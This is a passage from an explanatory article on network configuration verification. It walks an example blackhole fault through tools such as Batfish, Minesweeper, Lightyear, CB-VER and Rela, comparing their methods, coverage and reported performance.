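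Brown and colleagues avoid this by giving every router a colour that none of its neighbours has and letting only routers of one colour exchange routes at a time. Batfish also records the order in which announcements arrive, because routers use that order to break some ties. An engineer therefore gets the same answer on every run, which matters when comparing two snapshots, but the real network may settle on another possible answer.

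### Following sets of packets

There are far too many possible headers for a program to trace packets through the tables one at a time. In *Header Space Analysis*, Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012) proposed tracing whole sets of packets instead. They treat a header of L bits as a point in a space of 2^L points, regardless of protocol, and a router as a function that takes the set of points arriving at one port and returns the sets that leave through the others. Applying these functions in turn along a path gives the set of all headers that reach the end.

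This works because a router handles many packets the same way. A's forwarding table has four entries, so A can do at most four different things with a packet, and it treats all the addresses at site E alike. Engineers can also use sets to answer questions that they can't answer by tracing single packets. Kazemian and colleagues' examples include which headers can get from one host to another, and whether the network has any loops or blackholes (places where packets that should be delivered silently disappear). According to Anduo Wang's lecture on *Header Space Analysis*, the method verified reachability between two subnets in 13 seconds.

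A simple way to write a set is with wildcards. For three-bit headers, 1xx means the four headers that start with 1. A prefix is an expression of the same kind. Overlapping routes complicate this, because the longest matching prefix takes precedence. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flash*, give a general formula, which in terms of sets is

packets a rule handles = packets it matches − packets matched by any rule of higher priority

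B's discard route matches 65,536 addresses, but the route to F takes 32,768 of them, so the discard route handles the other 32,768. A's discard route still handles none.

Header space analysis stores results like these as differences between wildcard expressions, in its own data structure. Brown and colleagues chose binary decision diagrams (BDDs) instead because other programmers had already spent years making them fast.

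### Binary decision diagrams

A BDD is a flow chart that tests the bits of a header one by one. Suppose a header has only three bits. The first two give the destination address and the third gives the protocol, where 1 means SSH (a protocol for logging in to machines remotely). An access list permits all traffic to address 11, permits SSH to any address and denies everything else. It permits five of the eight possible headers: 001, 011, 101, 110 and 111.

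A full decision tree for this list tests all three bits on every branch, so it has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 tests and 8 results. To make the tree smaller, the program keeps one copy of any two identical parts and points to it from both places. It also removes any test whose two outcomes lead to the same place.

For addresses 00, 01 and 10, the protocol test is the same (permit SSH, deny the rest), so one copy is enough. For address 11, both outcomes are "permit", so that protocol test disappears. The second address bit no longer matters when the first is 0, because both outcomes lead to the same protocol test. Only three tests remain:

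| Test | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First address bit | go to the protocol bit | go to the second address bit |
| Second address bit | go to the protocol bit | permit |
| Protocol bit | deny | permit |

The savings are much larger with real headers. Describing the set of all packets for site E takes 17 tests, one for each fixed bit of 10.1.0.0/17. With a 104-bit header, that set contains 2^87 packets, about 1.5 × 10^26.

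For a given order of bits, each set has exactly one BDD, so a program can check almost immediately whether two sets are equal or whether a set is empty. The order greatly affects the BDD's size, and Batfish starts with the fields that routers filter or rewrite most often: the destination address, then the source address, then the destination port.

The number of bits barely depends on the size of the network. Batfish uses 261 bits for an IPv4 header and its own calculations, and the 11 real networks that Brown and colleagues tested needed at most six more. An extra bit can record, for example, whether a packet has passed through a firewall. To verify that all web traffic from the internet passes through that firewall, Batfish sets the bit there and then looks for packets that reach the web server with the bit unset.

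Some devices also change packets or keep a record of them. When a router rewrites addresses, Batfish uses a second set of address and port bits to relate the old header to the new one, then discards the old header. A stateful firewall lets a reply in only if it recorded the original request going out, so Batfish first calculates the outbound paths, works out which connections the firewall would record, and then calculates the return paths with those connections allowed.

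### Finding the blackhole

In the graph for the example network after the change, C has one edge to A and one to B, both labeled 10.1.0.0/16. A's edges to E and F are labeled with the two site prefixes. B has an edge to F labeled 10.1.128.0/17 and an edge labeled 10.1.0.0/17 to a node for dropped packets. A and B send anything outside 10.1.0.0/16 back to C.

The calculation starts with all packets for 10.1.0.0/16 at C and an empty set everywhere else. Each node sends its set along every edge, and the part that matches the edge's label gets through. The next node adds what it receives to its own set. The program doesn't need to know how C's hash divides the traffic, because it follows both edges with the full set. When nothing new arrives anywhere, it has the following sets:

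| Place | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10.1.0.0/16 | 10.1.0.0/16 |
| A | 10.1.0.0/16 | 10.1.0.0/16 |
| B | empty | 10.1.0.0/16 |
| Site E | 10.1.0.0/17 | 10.1.0.0/17 |
| Site F | 10.1.128.0/17 | 10.1.128.0/17 |
| Dropped at A | empty | empty |
| Dropped at B | empty | 10.1.0.0/17 (32,768 addresses) |

The rows for the two sites are the same before and after. A query that only checks whether packets from C can reach E would pass, because the path through A still works.

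Fogel and colleagues introduced a property called multipath consistency that catches this kind of fault. It requires that a flow's packets either reach the destination on every path or get dropped on every path. In the example, packets for all of 10.1.0.0/16 arrive on at least one path, and B drops packets for 10.1.0.0/17. The two sets overlap in 10.1.0.0/17, so the property is false for all 32,768 addresses at site E. The program can then give a counterexample, such as a packet to 10.1.5.9 that arrives through A but gets dropped at B. The query finds this fault even if the engineer doesn't suspect site E or mention it.

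On the real network, about half the flows from C to site E would fail. The fault would be easy to miss because C's hash sends every packet of a connection the same way, so a ping from C to one address at E would either always work or always fail. Fogel and colleagues point out that a failed connection usually retries from a different port, which gives it another chance at the working path. With an even split, four attempts in a row would fail one time in 16, so users would notice slow connections more often than a complete outage.

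Fogel and colleagues describe a similar fault in an example based on the configuration of a large university network. One router had a direct connection to a private prefix, while another had a discard route for the same prefix to keep outsiders away. Both announced the prefix into OSPF at the same cost, so a third router split its traffic for that prefix between a path that delivered it and one that dropped it. In the two university networks they studied, the operators confirmed that most of the violations Batfish found were real configuration errors.

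Multipath consistency can't detect a complete loss, however, because a flow that is dropped on every path is consistent. In the example, B currently sends packets from site F to site E along its default route to C, which forwards them through A. After the change, B's discard route drops them all. They have only one path, so the query reports nothing. A reachability check starting at B's port to F would find the problem, which is a good reason to run both kinds of check.

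### How Batfish became fast enough

The original Batfish did much of this work in Datalog, a logic programming language. The programmer writes facts, such as the cost of a link, and rules for deriving new facts, such as a route through a neighbour. A general-purpose engine then applies the rules until they produce no new facts. Routing fits this pattern well, and the engine records which facts led to which, so Batfish could trace a bad route back to the facts that produced it.

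Brown and colleagues eventually removed Datalog for several reasons. Real routing policies use arithmetic and text patterns that are awkward or impossible to express in it. The developers also couldn't control the order in which the engine calculated routes, so it might compute BGP routes from unfinished OSPF routes and have to redo them. For some networks, this lack of control meant that the calculation gave different results from run to run or never finished. The engine also kept every intermediate route in memory, including those that routers would reject. The developers rewrote the route calculation in Java, but lost Datalog's automatic explanations and had to build a replacement.

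On a campus network with 75 devices, the new version of Batfish computed forwarding tables 1,500 times faster than the old one. Verification, which had switched to BDDs, was 12 times faster. The factor of 1,500 comes from that one network because the original program can't handle features of the other ten in the study, and larger networks might show a different ratio. Still, the improvement is large enough that engineers can run Batfish, which used to take hours, on every change.

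The current version's times on five of the 11 networks, measured on a laptop, give a better idea of what to expect:

| Network | Devices | Routes | Parsing | Computing tables | Multipath consistency query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 75 | 69,000 | 11 s | 6 s | 2.4 s |
| Data centre | 124 | 151,000 | 5 s | 5 s | 0.3 s |
| Backbone | 244 | 774,000 | 14 s | 12 s | 4.6 s |
| Data centre | 1,283 | 180,000 | 47 s | 48 s | 19.8 s |
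| Data centre | 2,735 | 15.9 million | 72 s | 201 s | 16.9 s |

The query times exclude building the graph, which Batfish does once per snapshot. This took 19 seconds for the largest network. After that, finding which sources can reach a given destination took about 0.05 seconds. An engineer could therefore load that network's snapshot, compute the tables and run 100 such queries in about 5 minutes.

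A network's size is a poor predictor of how long the calculation takes. The campus network took longer than a data centre with more devices and twice as many routes, probably because data centres tend to have simpler policies. The developers made these measurements themselves, and the measurements cover speed but not accuracy.

### Recalculating only what changed

Batfish doesn't reparse unchanged files, but it recomputes all the routes even if the engineer has added only one line. Most of this work is unnecessary. *Differential Network Analysis*, by Zhang, Gember-Jacobson and colleagues, examined three months of changes to a university backbone with 28 routers and about 75,000 lines of configuration. The average change affected 228 lines and altered 146 of roughly 25,000 forwarding rules, or about 0.6%.

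Their program, DNA, keeps the previous results in memory and computes only the differences. For the change to B, it would work as follows:

1. It adds the record for B's summary and follows the consequences. Two tables change: B gains a discard route, and C gains B as a second next hop for 10.1.0.0/16.
2. It updates the graph. DNA groups packets into equivalence classes, which are sets of packets that get the same treatment everywhere. The example has three: addresses at E, addresses at F, and all others. The classes for E and F gain the edge from C to B. At B, the class for E moves from the edge towards C to the node for dropped packets.
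3. It follows only the affected classes, starting at B and C instead of at every entrance to the network, and lists the properties that have changed.

One of those properties is reachability, which Zhang and colleagues define as whether packets *can* get from one port to another. DNA would therefore report that packets entering B from F can no longer reach E. It would not report that half of C's flows to E disappear, because C can still reach E through A. The paper's claim that differences in reachability also reveal blackholes is true only when no other path works.

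DNA is fast on small changes. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 66 real changes to the university backbone, and 90% took less than a second each, while Batfish took over 500 seconds for each one. Most of that gap comes from Batfish checking reachability between all pairs of ports from scratch. For computing the forwarding tables alone, DNA needed less than 0.12 seconds for over 90% of the changes, and Batfish needed more than 4 seconds. Batfish's 4 seconds would hardly bother an engineer preparing a single change, so the speed matters more to a program that tries thousands of variants.

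DNA analyzed about a fifth of the changes in less than 10 milliseconds because they had no effect on forwarding. An engineer reading the configuration would have trouble being sure that these changes had no effect.

Incremental calculation loses its speed advantage when a large part of the network changes. In a test on the same backbone, Zhang and colleagues shut down more and more of its 50 links. When more than 25 were down, computing the new routes incrementally on one processor core was slower than recomputing them from scratch with Batfish.

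DNA calculates routes with a version of Datalog, the language that Batfish abandoned. This version works out how to update earlier results, so the developers didn't have to program the updates themselves. They still ran into one of the old problems: BGP compares routes on many criteria, and expressing them all as rules was slow. Choosing the best route with an ordinary function instead made the calculation about 40% faster. DNA's routing code is only about 800 lines and covers BGP, OSPF and static routes. Covering as many vendors and features as Batfish does would take much more work.

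### Networks too large for one computer

The largest data centres have more routes than one computer can hold in memory. *S2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by dividing the calculation among several servers. Researchers from Xi'an Jiaotong University and ByteDance built S2 on Batfish and changed only about 500 lines of the original code.

S2 first divides the routers among the servers so that each server handles a similar number of routes and few links cross between servers. If two neighbouring routers are on different servers, each server has a stand-in for the missing neighbour and fetches its routes over the network. To save memory, the servers compute one group of prefixes at a time. Prefixes that depend on each other must stay in the same group. In the example, the summary 10.1.0.0/16 exists only because of the two /17s inside it, so all three share a group. When a set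 of packets crosses to another server during verification, S2 sends the set's BDD to that server.

On a real data centre with about 16,000 switches and 200 million IPv4 routes, S2 finished in about 16 minutes and used about 25 gigabytes of memory. Wang and colleagues also report that S2 can verify networks with 10,000 routers and a billion routes within two hours. Sixteen minutes is short enough for a check before a maintenance window, but slow for an engineer who wants to try one idea after another.

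Checking the forwarding tables adds to the cost of computing the routes. Flash, a program by Guo and colleagues, checks finished tables. They estimate that one run on rented servers costs 7 cents for a network with over 6,000 devices and 37 million rules, so the computing cost of the check is no reason to skip it on any change.

Wang and colleagues found no earlier simulation-based verifier with reported results above 10,000 switches. *ACORN* (Raghunathan, Beckett and colleagues, 2022) presents a different kind of verifier, which verified reachability in networks of about 37,000 routers. It describes all the stable sets of routes that the configurations allow as one large logical formula, and a general-purpose solver searches it for a violation. To keep the formula manageable, ACORN leaves out some details of how routers choose between routes and lets the solver consider more choices than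 a real router would make. A property that is true for all of these choices is also true for the real ones, but a reported violation may be a false alarm.

The 37,000 routers were in artificial data centre networks with a regular layout and simple routing policies. S2's result on 16,000 real switches is probably more useful to an operator whose network has grown over years and contains equipment from several vendors.

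## Checking link failures and routes from other networks

Links and routes from other networks can change after a snapshot is taken, even if nobody edits a configuration. The routers then compute new forwarding tables that nobody has checked. In *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*, Beckett, Gupta and colleagues (2017) call the combination of working links and outside routes the network's environment. Each run of Batfish checks only one environment.

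### Six links, six failures

To repair the blackhole in the example network, the engineer connects site E to router B as well as to A.

```
        C
       / \
      A   B
      |\ /|
      | X |
      |/ \|
      E   F
```

The network now has six links. Both A and B have an entry for each site, a discard route for the summary 10.1.0.0/16 and a default route to C. With all six links up, every packet from C arrives, whichever router C picks.

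If the link from A to F fails, A loses its route to F but still has one to E, which is enough for it to keep announcing the summary. C receives no notice of the failure and keeps sending about half of F's flows to A. A's discard route now drops a packet for 10.1.200.7, although B could have delivered it.

| Failed link | Summaries that C has | Packets from C to the sites |
|---|---|---|
| C–A | B's only | all arrive through B |
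| C–B | A's only | all arrive through A |
| A–E | both | A drops about half the flows to E |
| A–F | both | A drops about half the flows to F |
| B–E | both | B drops about half the flows to E |
| B–F | both | B drops about half the flows to F |

Losing a link to C does no harm, because C also loses the summary route it received over that link and sends all traffic over the other link. If the sites together receive 800 megabits per second, the remaining 1-gigabit link will be 80% full.

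Part of this weakness already exists in the current network, where only A announces the summary. A failure between A and F therefore makes A drop all traffic from the core to F, even though B's link to F still works.

One repair is for A and B to announce the two site prefixes to C instead of the summary. When the link from A to F fails, A withdraws 10.1.128.0/17 and C sends packets for F only to B. None of the six single failures then causes a loss, but C loses the benefits of the summary. An operator with hundreds of sites might prefer to keep the summary, add a link between A and B, and have the two routers exchange their site routes over it. A can then pass packets for F to B when the link from A to F is down.

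With this second repair, the network has seven links and survives the failure of any one of them. Seven of the 21 possible pairs of failures still cause a loss. Three of those pairs cut off C or a site completely, which no configuration can prevent. In the other four, the link between A and B fails along with one of the links to a site, which brings back the original fault.

### Counting the cases

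A network with n links has n possible single-link failures and n(n − 1)/2 possible failures of two links at once. With 1,000 links, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million combinations of three. In tests by Brown and colleagues, Batfish took 12 seconds to compute the tables of a backbone with 244 devices. At that speed, one computer would need 3 hours and 20 minutes for 1,000 single failures, 69 days for the pairs and 63 years for the combinations of three.

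Testing each link failure on its own is therefore practical, and more computers would make it practical to test pairs of failures too. Pairs matter in a large network. If each of 1,000 links is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are down at once about 26% of the time. Most of these pairs will be far apart and harmless, but finding the others takes a calculation. Some programs weight failures by likelihood. *BGPFuzz* (2025) names NetDice as a probabilistic tool for assessing how well a network tolerates link failures.

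Verifiers cannot check every possible route from outside networks one by one. A neighbouring network can announce any of about 8.6 billion possible IPv4 prefixes, and each announcement comes with attributes that affect how routers rank it. *BGPFuzz* attributes several recent incidents to BGP's default trust in neighbouring routers, whose announcements the protocol has no built-in way to validate.

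Suppose another operator's network connects to C in the example and announces 10.1.5.0/24, by mistake or on purpose. C accepts the route unless a filter blocks it. The /24 is more specific than the summary, so C sends packets for 256 of site E's addresses to the other operator. A snapshot taken the day before would not show the problem. A useful check must determine whether *any* announcement from that neighbour could divert E's packets, so it has to treat the announcement as an unknown.

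### Routing as a set of constraints

Minesweeper, built by Beckett and colleagues, treats link failures and routes from other networks as unknowns. It writes down the conditions that the network must satisfy once its routes have settled, rather than simulating how routes are exchanged. It then adds the condition that the desired property is false and runs an SMT solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property is true in every stable state.

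Here is a small encoding for packets from C to site F in the six-link network. Each "fail" variable is 1 if that link is down and 0 if it is up.

```
A has a route to F:        routeA   = not failAF
A announces the summary:   summaryA = (not failAE) or (not failAF)
C sends packets to A:      useA     = summaryA and (not failCA)

(the same three lines for B)

At most one failure:
  failCA + failCB + failAE + failAF + failBE + failBF ≤ 1

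The property is false:
  (useA and not routeA) or (useB and not routeB)
```

One solution is failAF = 1 with all the others at 0, which is the failure described above. If the limit is 0 instead of 1, there is no solution, so the network has no such fault while all links are up. The first repair replaces summaryA with routeA in the third line. C then uses A only if A has a route to F, and the formula has no solution however many links fail. This proves the property for all 64 combinations of the six links without trying each one. The proof covers only the paths that C uses, so the property is still true if both of F's links fail and C has no route to F.

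The real formulas are much longer. Minesweeper describes each routing message by its prefix length, local preference (a BGP setting that outranks path length), metric and several other fields. It represents a router's choice by requiring the best route to equal one of the available routes and be at least as good as all of them. For a neighbour outside the network, it leaves the message's fields unconstrained, so the solver can give them any values.

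Beckett and colleagues ran Minesweeper on 152 networks belonging to a large cloud provider, each with 2 to 25 routers. They checked four properties and found 120 violations, even though the networks had been in operation for years.

- In 67 cases, a neighbour could announce the address of a router's management interface, which engineers use to log in, and divert the traffic meant for it.
- In 29 cases, routers with the same role had different access lists, usually because one router had an extra or missing entry. Beckett and colleagues suspect copy-and-paste mistakes.
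- In 24 cases, routers dropped packets deep inside the network. Most of these were not serious, but the network could have dropped the packets earlier.
- The fourth property was that any two routers that can reach each other can still do so after any single failure. Minesweeper found no violations of it.

The researchers didn't have the operators' requirements, so they chose properties that such networks would normally be expected to have. The 67 diversions are still a strong argument for checking routes from other networks, because no calculation using an ordinary day's routes would have revealed them.

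Each check took less than 1.5 seconds. On artificial data centres with up to 405 routers, the slowest properties took under 5 minutes. But *LIGHTYEAR* (Tang, Beckett and colleagues, 2022) reports that Minesweeper didn't finish within two hours on a network of 40 routers in which every router has a BGP session with every other. This is probably because Minesweeper needs an extra copy of the network's constraints for every router that uses BGP internally.

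Minesweeper also omits some detail to keep its formulas manageable. It considers the routes for only one packet at a time, though that can be any packet. According to Beckett and colleagues, a router in their model has a summary for that packet if it has a more specific route for the same packet. A model that followed this rule literally would miss the fault in the example. A's route to E doesn't match a packet for F, so in the model A would stop announcing the summary when its link to F failed. The small encoding above finds the fault only because its second line includes the link to E. Six runs of Batfish, each with a different link down, would also find it. For single failures, simulating each one in a more detailed model can be safer.

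Minesweeper is also limited to stable states, so it doesn't cover what happens while routers are still exchanging routes. If a network never settles, the formula has no solution, and the property appears to be true.

### Graph algorithms and direct search

ARC, a program from 2016, converts the configurations into a weighted graph in which packets follow the path with the lowest total weight. Questions about failures then become standard graph problems, which don't need a general-purpose solver. For example, the smallest number of link failures that can cut one point off from another equals the largest number of paths between them that share no link, which a computer can find quickly without listing any failures.

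The graph has to represent the routers' behaviour as well as the cables. In the six-link network, C has two separate paths to F, so F would appear to survive any single failure in a graph of the cables alone, but A still drops half of F's flows. Many configurations don't fit into a graph like ARC's. Beckett and colleagues give the examples of networks that use BGP internally or set local preferences. They also say that ARC covers all failures but not all possible routes from other networks.

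*Tiramisu* (Abhashkumar, Gember-Jacobson and Akella, 2019) models a network as a graph with several layers, so that BGP, OSPF and the local networks beneath them can affect one another. It answers some questions by following paths through this graph and others by solving integer linear programs, which are optimization problems with whole-number unknowns. It took less than 0.12 seconds per property on networks with about 160 devices, and the paper reports that it was 10 to 600 times faster than earlier programs. At that speed, an engineer could check failures after every edit.

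Plankton groups packets that the network treats alike. For each group, it runs the routing calculation under the possible failures and checks the property in every stable state the routers might reach. *Plankton* (2019) argues that an SMT solver makes the problem much harder than necessary, because the simple algorithms that routers use find the result faster than a general search does.

The faster programs give up some coverage of outside routes. In a comparison by Tang and colleagues, Minesweeper is the only one of the earlier programs that covers both failures and arbitrary announcements from neighbours. ARC, Tiramisu and Plankton cover failures but assume particular outside routes. They are therefore well suited to a data centre with few outside connections, but not to a backbone with hundreds of neighbours.

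### Proving a property one router at a time

All of these programs analyse the network as a whole, and the work they do grows much faster than the network does. A modular verifier instead checks each router separately against a few local conditions. If every router meets them, a general theorem guarantees the property for the whole network.

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with three connected routers. R1 connects to one internet provider (ISP1), R2 to another (ISP2), and R3 to a customer. Routes from ISP1 must never reach ISP2, or the network might carry traffic between the two providers. The configuration uses BGP communities, labels that routers can attach to routes. R1 attaches the label 100:1 to every route from ISP1, and R2 doesn't send routes with that label to ISP2.

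The engineer supplies the key condition that, inside the network, every route from ISP1 has the label 100:1. Lightyear then generates three kinds of check and gives each to a solver.

1. R1's incoming filter attaches the label to every possible route from ISP1.
2. R2's outgoing filter towards ISP2 rejects every route with the label.
3. No other filter in the network removes the label.

Together, the checks prove the property because a route from ISP1 gets the label at its first step, keeps it at every later step, and is rejected by a filter at the last one. The third check is easy to forget, but without it the other two don't prove the property for the whole network.

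The first check does not restrict ISP1's routes, so the proof covers any route ISP1 might announce. It also covers any combination of failures, because a failure can only remove paths that a route might take. If an engineer later edits R3's configuration, Lightyear needs to repeat only the checks for R3.

Proving that a route *does* arrive is harder. To show that the customer's routes reach ISP2, the engineer must name a path, here R3 to R2. Lightyear checks that every filter on the path lets the routes through and that no unsuitable competing route can replace them. This can show, for example, that R2 rejects the customer's routes if the customer attaches the label 100:1 to them, so R3 has to remove labels from whatever the customer sends. The guarantee holds only while every link on the path is up, so it would not help much in the example network, where the loss begins when a link on the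 path fails.

Tang and colleagues used Lightyear for six months on a large cloud provider's network with hundreds of routers and tens of thousands of BGP sessions. They checked that routers reject 11 kinds of bad route from neighbours and found 11 configuration errors. None had caused an immediate problem, but a failure or new announcement could have triggered them. In a separate check on reused private addresses, they found an undocumented label that could have redirected traffic. Each property took at most 15 minutes to check, even when the checks ran one after another. The local conditions took some human work because the researchers had to ask the operators whether each violation was an error or an undocumented exception.

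### Avoiding circular proofs

Local checks can accept false claims that support each other. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two neighbouring routers, v and d. A third router sends v a genuine route with a local preference of 100. An engineer wrongly claims that v and d both end up with routes of preference 200, although no router ever created such a route. The check on v succeeds because a route of 200 from d would beat the genuine one, and the check on d succeeds because v would send it a route of 200.

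Their program, Timepiece, prevents this by adding time to the conditions. The engineer describes which routes each router may have at step 0, step 1 and so on. At step 0, neither v nor d has any route, so the false claim fails immediately. If the engineer changes the claim to "preference 200 or no route", it fails one step later, when v receives the genuine route and has no better route.

Timepiece verified a filtering policy on an artificial data centre with 2,000 routers in 2.37 minutes, using 96 processor cores. A verifier that analysed the whole network at once had not finished checking 80 routers after two hours. However, Timepiece requires the engineer to specify when routes arrive, and its proof assumes that all routers exchange routes in lockstep. Real routers don't, and the order of events can affect which stable state a network reaches.

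*CB-VER* (Zhang, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. For each router, the engineer describes the routes it might have at any time and the narrower set it should have once it settles. CB-VER then checks what happens on each link when the sender has settled and sends its route. If the receiver must then have a route in its own settled set, whatever it had before, CB-VER adds the link to a graph. The property is proved if this graph connects every router to the origin of the route. The reasoning can't be circular, because every chain of it starts at the origin. The proof allows for messages that arrive late or out of order, and the researchers verified the underlying theory with Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs.

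If the graph stays connected after the removal of any k edges, the property still holds after any k failures. In a Batfish tutorial network with 13 routers on three continents, CB-VER found that a single failure between Seattle and Tokyo could cut off Hong Kong's route to Houston. Hong Kong has a link to Paris, but the graph includes it only in the direction from Hong Kong to Paris.

CB-VER verified every property on artificial data centres with 2,000 routers within 20 minutes. The researchers also tested it on an old configuration of Internet2, a real network with 10 internal routers, 283 outside neighbours and more than 100,000 lines of configuration.

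| Property | CB-VER | Timepiece | Whole-network verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes marked as internal never go to neighbours | 3 counterexamples, 22 seconds | passed, 42.4 minutes | out of memory |
| Internal routers reject prefixes that should never appear on the internet | 1 counterexample, 121 seconds | passed, 11.1 minutes | out of memory |
| Internal routers can reach one another | passed, 74 seconds | passed, 11.4 minutes | unfinished after 24 hours |

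Timepiece passed the first two properties because its specifications left out some locations. Two sound verifiers can therefore disagree about the same network if their users describe the requirement differently. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the four counterexamples violate the properties in their BGP model, but caution that other constraints in the real network might rule them out.

Timepiece and CB-VER could both miss the fault in the example network. Both check which routes a router has, and C has a route for F's addresses in all six failure cases. A proof that C always has a route would therefore succeed even though A drops the packets. Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues state that Timepiece cannot check multipath consistency, the property that this fault violates.

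For Internet2, CB-VER reports that internal reachability survives any eight failures. This would be expected if each of the ten internal routers had a BGP session with the other nine, which suggests that the edges in the graph are sessions rather than cables. Several sessions can share one cable, so a single cut could cause many of those eight failures at once. Before relying on such a number, an operator needs to work out which sessions each physical link carries and remove them from the graph together.

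## Stating the intended change and comparing before with after

A verifier proves only the property an engineer gives it. In the example network, the original change to router B passes the check "packets from C can reach site E", even though it creates a blackhole. The engineer therefore has to state what a change should do, precisely enough for a program to check it.

### One sentence with several meanings

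English is often too vague for this. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" has at least four readings:

- Every host in A reaches every host in B.
- Some host in A reaches every host in B.
- Every host in A reaches some host in B.
- Some host in A reaches some host in B.

If A is a company's offices and B is its two name servers, the third reading is probably right, because an office needs only one working name server. If B is a set of different applications, the first reading is more likely. The engineer may also have to choose between "every" and "some" for packets and for paths, which makes at least 16 combinations. The check in the example passes because it means "on some path".

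Batfish originally accepted properties as logical formulas with explicit quantifiers ("every" and "some"). Its developers found it impractical to expect network engineers to write these formulas, so they replaced them with ready-made queries that engineers can adjust.

Even a precise property can produce violations that nobody cares about. They can arise from forged source addresses, or because a firewall drops packets from low-numbered source ports or packets marked as replies to a connection that the destination never opened. Some of these cases come from a device's default behaviour, which doesn't appear in the configuration, so Brown and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect engineers to exclude them all in advance. Batfish uses narrower queries and default assumptions to reduce these irrelevant violations, but its developers say they have found no complete solution. Each default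 assumption also narrows what the proof covers, so an engineer who is worried about forged addresses has to make sure the query includes them.

### Where the properties come from

Some properties should hold whatever else changes. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of never blocking DNS traffic and always blocking SSH from outside. Other rules apply to almost any network. Batfish can check, for example, that no two interfaces have the same address and that every routing policy a configuration refers to exists. A violation of such a rule usually points straight to the faulty line.

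Standing rules are too coarse to show whether a particular change did what it was meant to do. Suppose an engineer wants to move all traffic from one link to another before maintenance. To check this using only the new snapshot, the engineer would have to list all the traffic on the old link and require it to use the new one, then list all other traffic in the network with its exact paths and require those paths to stay the same. Alibaba Cloud's backbone, which Xu and colleagues studied, has about a million classes of traffic with different paths, too many to list by hand.

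A program can also mine rules from existing configurations. *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Config2Spec as inferring specifications for a whole network this way. Mining gives an operator without written rules an easy starting point, but a program can't tell from the configurations alone whether a behaviour is intentional.

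Suppose the engineer had already deployed the original change to B. A mining program would find that packets from site F entering the network at B never reach site E. A deliberate block between two customers looks the same, so the program might turn the fault into a rule, and a later repair would violate that rule. Minesweeper's results on long-running cloud networks showed that old errors are common enough for this to matter. Someone who knows the network should therefore review mined rules before anyone uses them to block changes.

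### Comparing two snapshots

Comparing the network before and after a change avoids most of this writing, because the old snapshot already describes everything that should stay the same. The simplest comparison is differential reachability. A program computes the forwarding for each snapshot and then subtracts one set of packets from the other:

lost = packets delivered before − packets delivered after

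gained = packets delivered after − packets delivered before

The original change loses all of 10.1.0.0/17 for packets that enter B from site F. For packets that start at C, it loses nothing if "delivered" means that at least one path works, but it loses all of 10.1.0.0/17 if every path has to work.

Batfish can compare snapshots, but a person has to decide which differences are errors. Differential reachability also ignores the path packets take, even though many changes are meant to alter that path.

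Engineers at Alibaba Cloud therefore compare paths. They simulate both snapshots, compute the path of every flow that crossed the network in the last hour, and group flows with identical paths. They then read through the groups whose paths differ between the snapshots. There can be tens of thousands of these groups, and Xu and colleagues report that an experienced engineer can check only tens per day. At 50 a day, 10,000 groups would take one engineer 200 working days, so engineers sometimes check only a sample.

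Engineers at Alibaba Cloud needed four attempts over three weeks to make a change that would keep traffic between two regions from passing through a third.

1. The first attempt had no effect, because routers in the third region announced the routes with a high local preference.
2. The second moved the traffic, but a typing error also rerouted unrelated traffic.
3. The third fixed the typing error. The traffic still passed through one group of routers in the third region, because of an old mistake in the link costs.
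4. The fourth worked.

The problem with the link costs was already visible in the second attempt. The engineers missed it among 46 groups of differences.

### Writing the change in Rela

Rela, a program by Xu and colleagues, compares paths automatically. The engineer writes a short specification of how the paths should change, and Rela reports only the differences that violate it.

The basic unit is `zone : modifier`. The zone is a pattern that selects paths. A dot stands for any location, an asterisk for any number of repetitions and a vertical bar for "or", so `C.*` selects every path that starts at C. The path of a discarded packet ends at a special location called `drop`. The modifier states what should happen to the paths in the zone:

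| Modifier | Paths required after the change |
|---|---|
| `preserve` | the same as before |
| `add(P)` | the old paths, plus those in P |
| `remove(P)` | the old paths, minus those in P |
| `replace(P, Q)` | those in Q instead of those in P, with the rest unchanged |
| `any(P)` | at least one path in P, and none outside P |
| `drop` | only paths that end in a drop |

Engineers can join rules with `>>`, which applies the second rule only to paths outside the first rule's zone. They can also use `if` to limit a rule to packets with certain source addresses, destination addresses or priorities.

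The engineer in the example might describe the change to B like this: traffic from the core to either site may go through A or B and must arrive, and nothing else changes. In Rela's notation, this becomes:

```
spec share :=
  if (dst in 10.1.0.0/17) {
    C.* : any(C(A|B)E);
    >>
    .*  : preserve;
  } else {
    if (dst in 10.1.128.0/17) {
      C.* : any(C(A|B)F);
      >>
      .*  : preserve;
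    } else {
      .*  : preserve;
    }
  }
```

The first block covers packets for site E. Those that start at C must go through A or B and arrive at E, while those that start elsewhere must keep their old paths. The second block does the same for site F, and the last line preserves the paths of all other traffic.

This specification also accepts a change that does nothing, because the old path C-A-E satisfies `any` on its own. To prove that C will use both links, the engineer can write the rule for E as `C.* : add(CBE)`, which requires the new path as well as the old one. Xu and colleagues found that writing specifications takes careful thought about such cases, but is feasible because the specifications are short.

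### Turning the check into automata

Rela can't compare two lists of paths, because a pattern such as `.*` matches infinitely many paths and even a real network can have too many to list. One flow in Alibaba Cloud's backbone had 100 million paths, counting parallel links separately.

Rela uses finite automata instead. A finite automaton is a set of states connected by arrows, with a location on each arrow. A path belongs to the automaton's set if its locations lead from the start state to an accepting state. After the original change, the automaton for packets from C to site E looks like this:

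```
start --C--> 1 --A--> 2 --E-----> accept
             1 --B--> 3 --drop--> accept
```

Automata stay small because paths with a common section can share the states for that section. Rela stores the 100 million paths as a graph with 38 routers and 50,000 links, then converts the graph into an automaton.

Rela also translates the specification into two transducers. A transducer is an automaton with an input and an output on each arrow, so it can rewrite one path as another. The change is correct if

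old paths rewritten by the first transducer = new paths rewritten by the second

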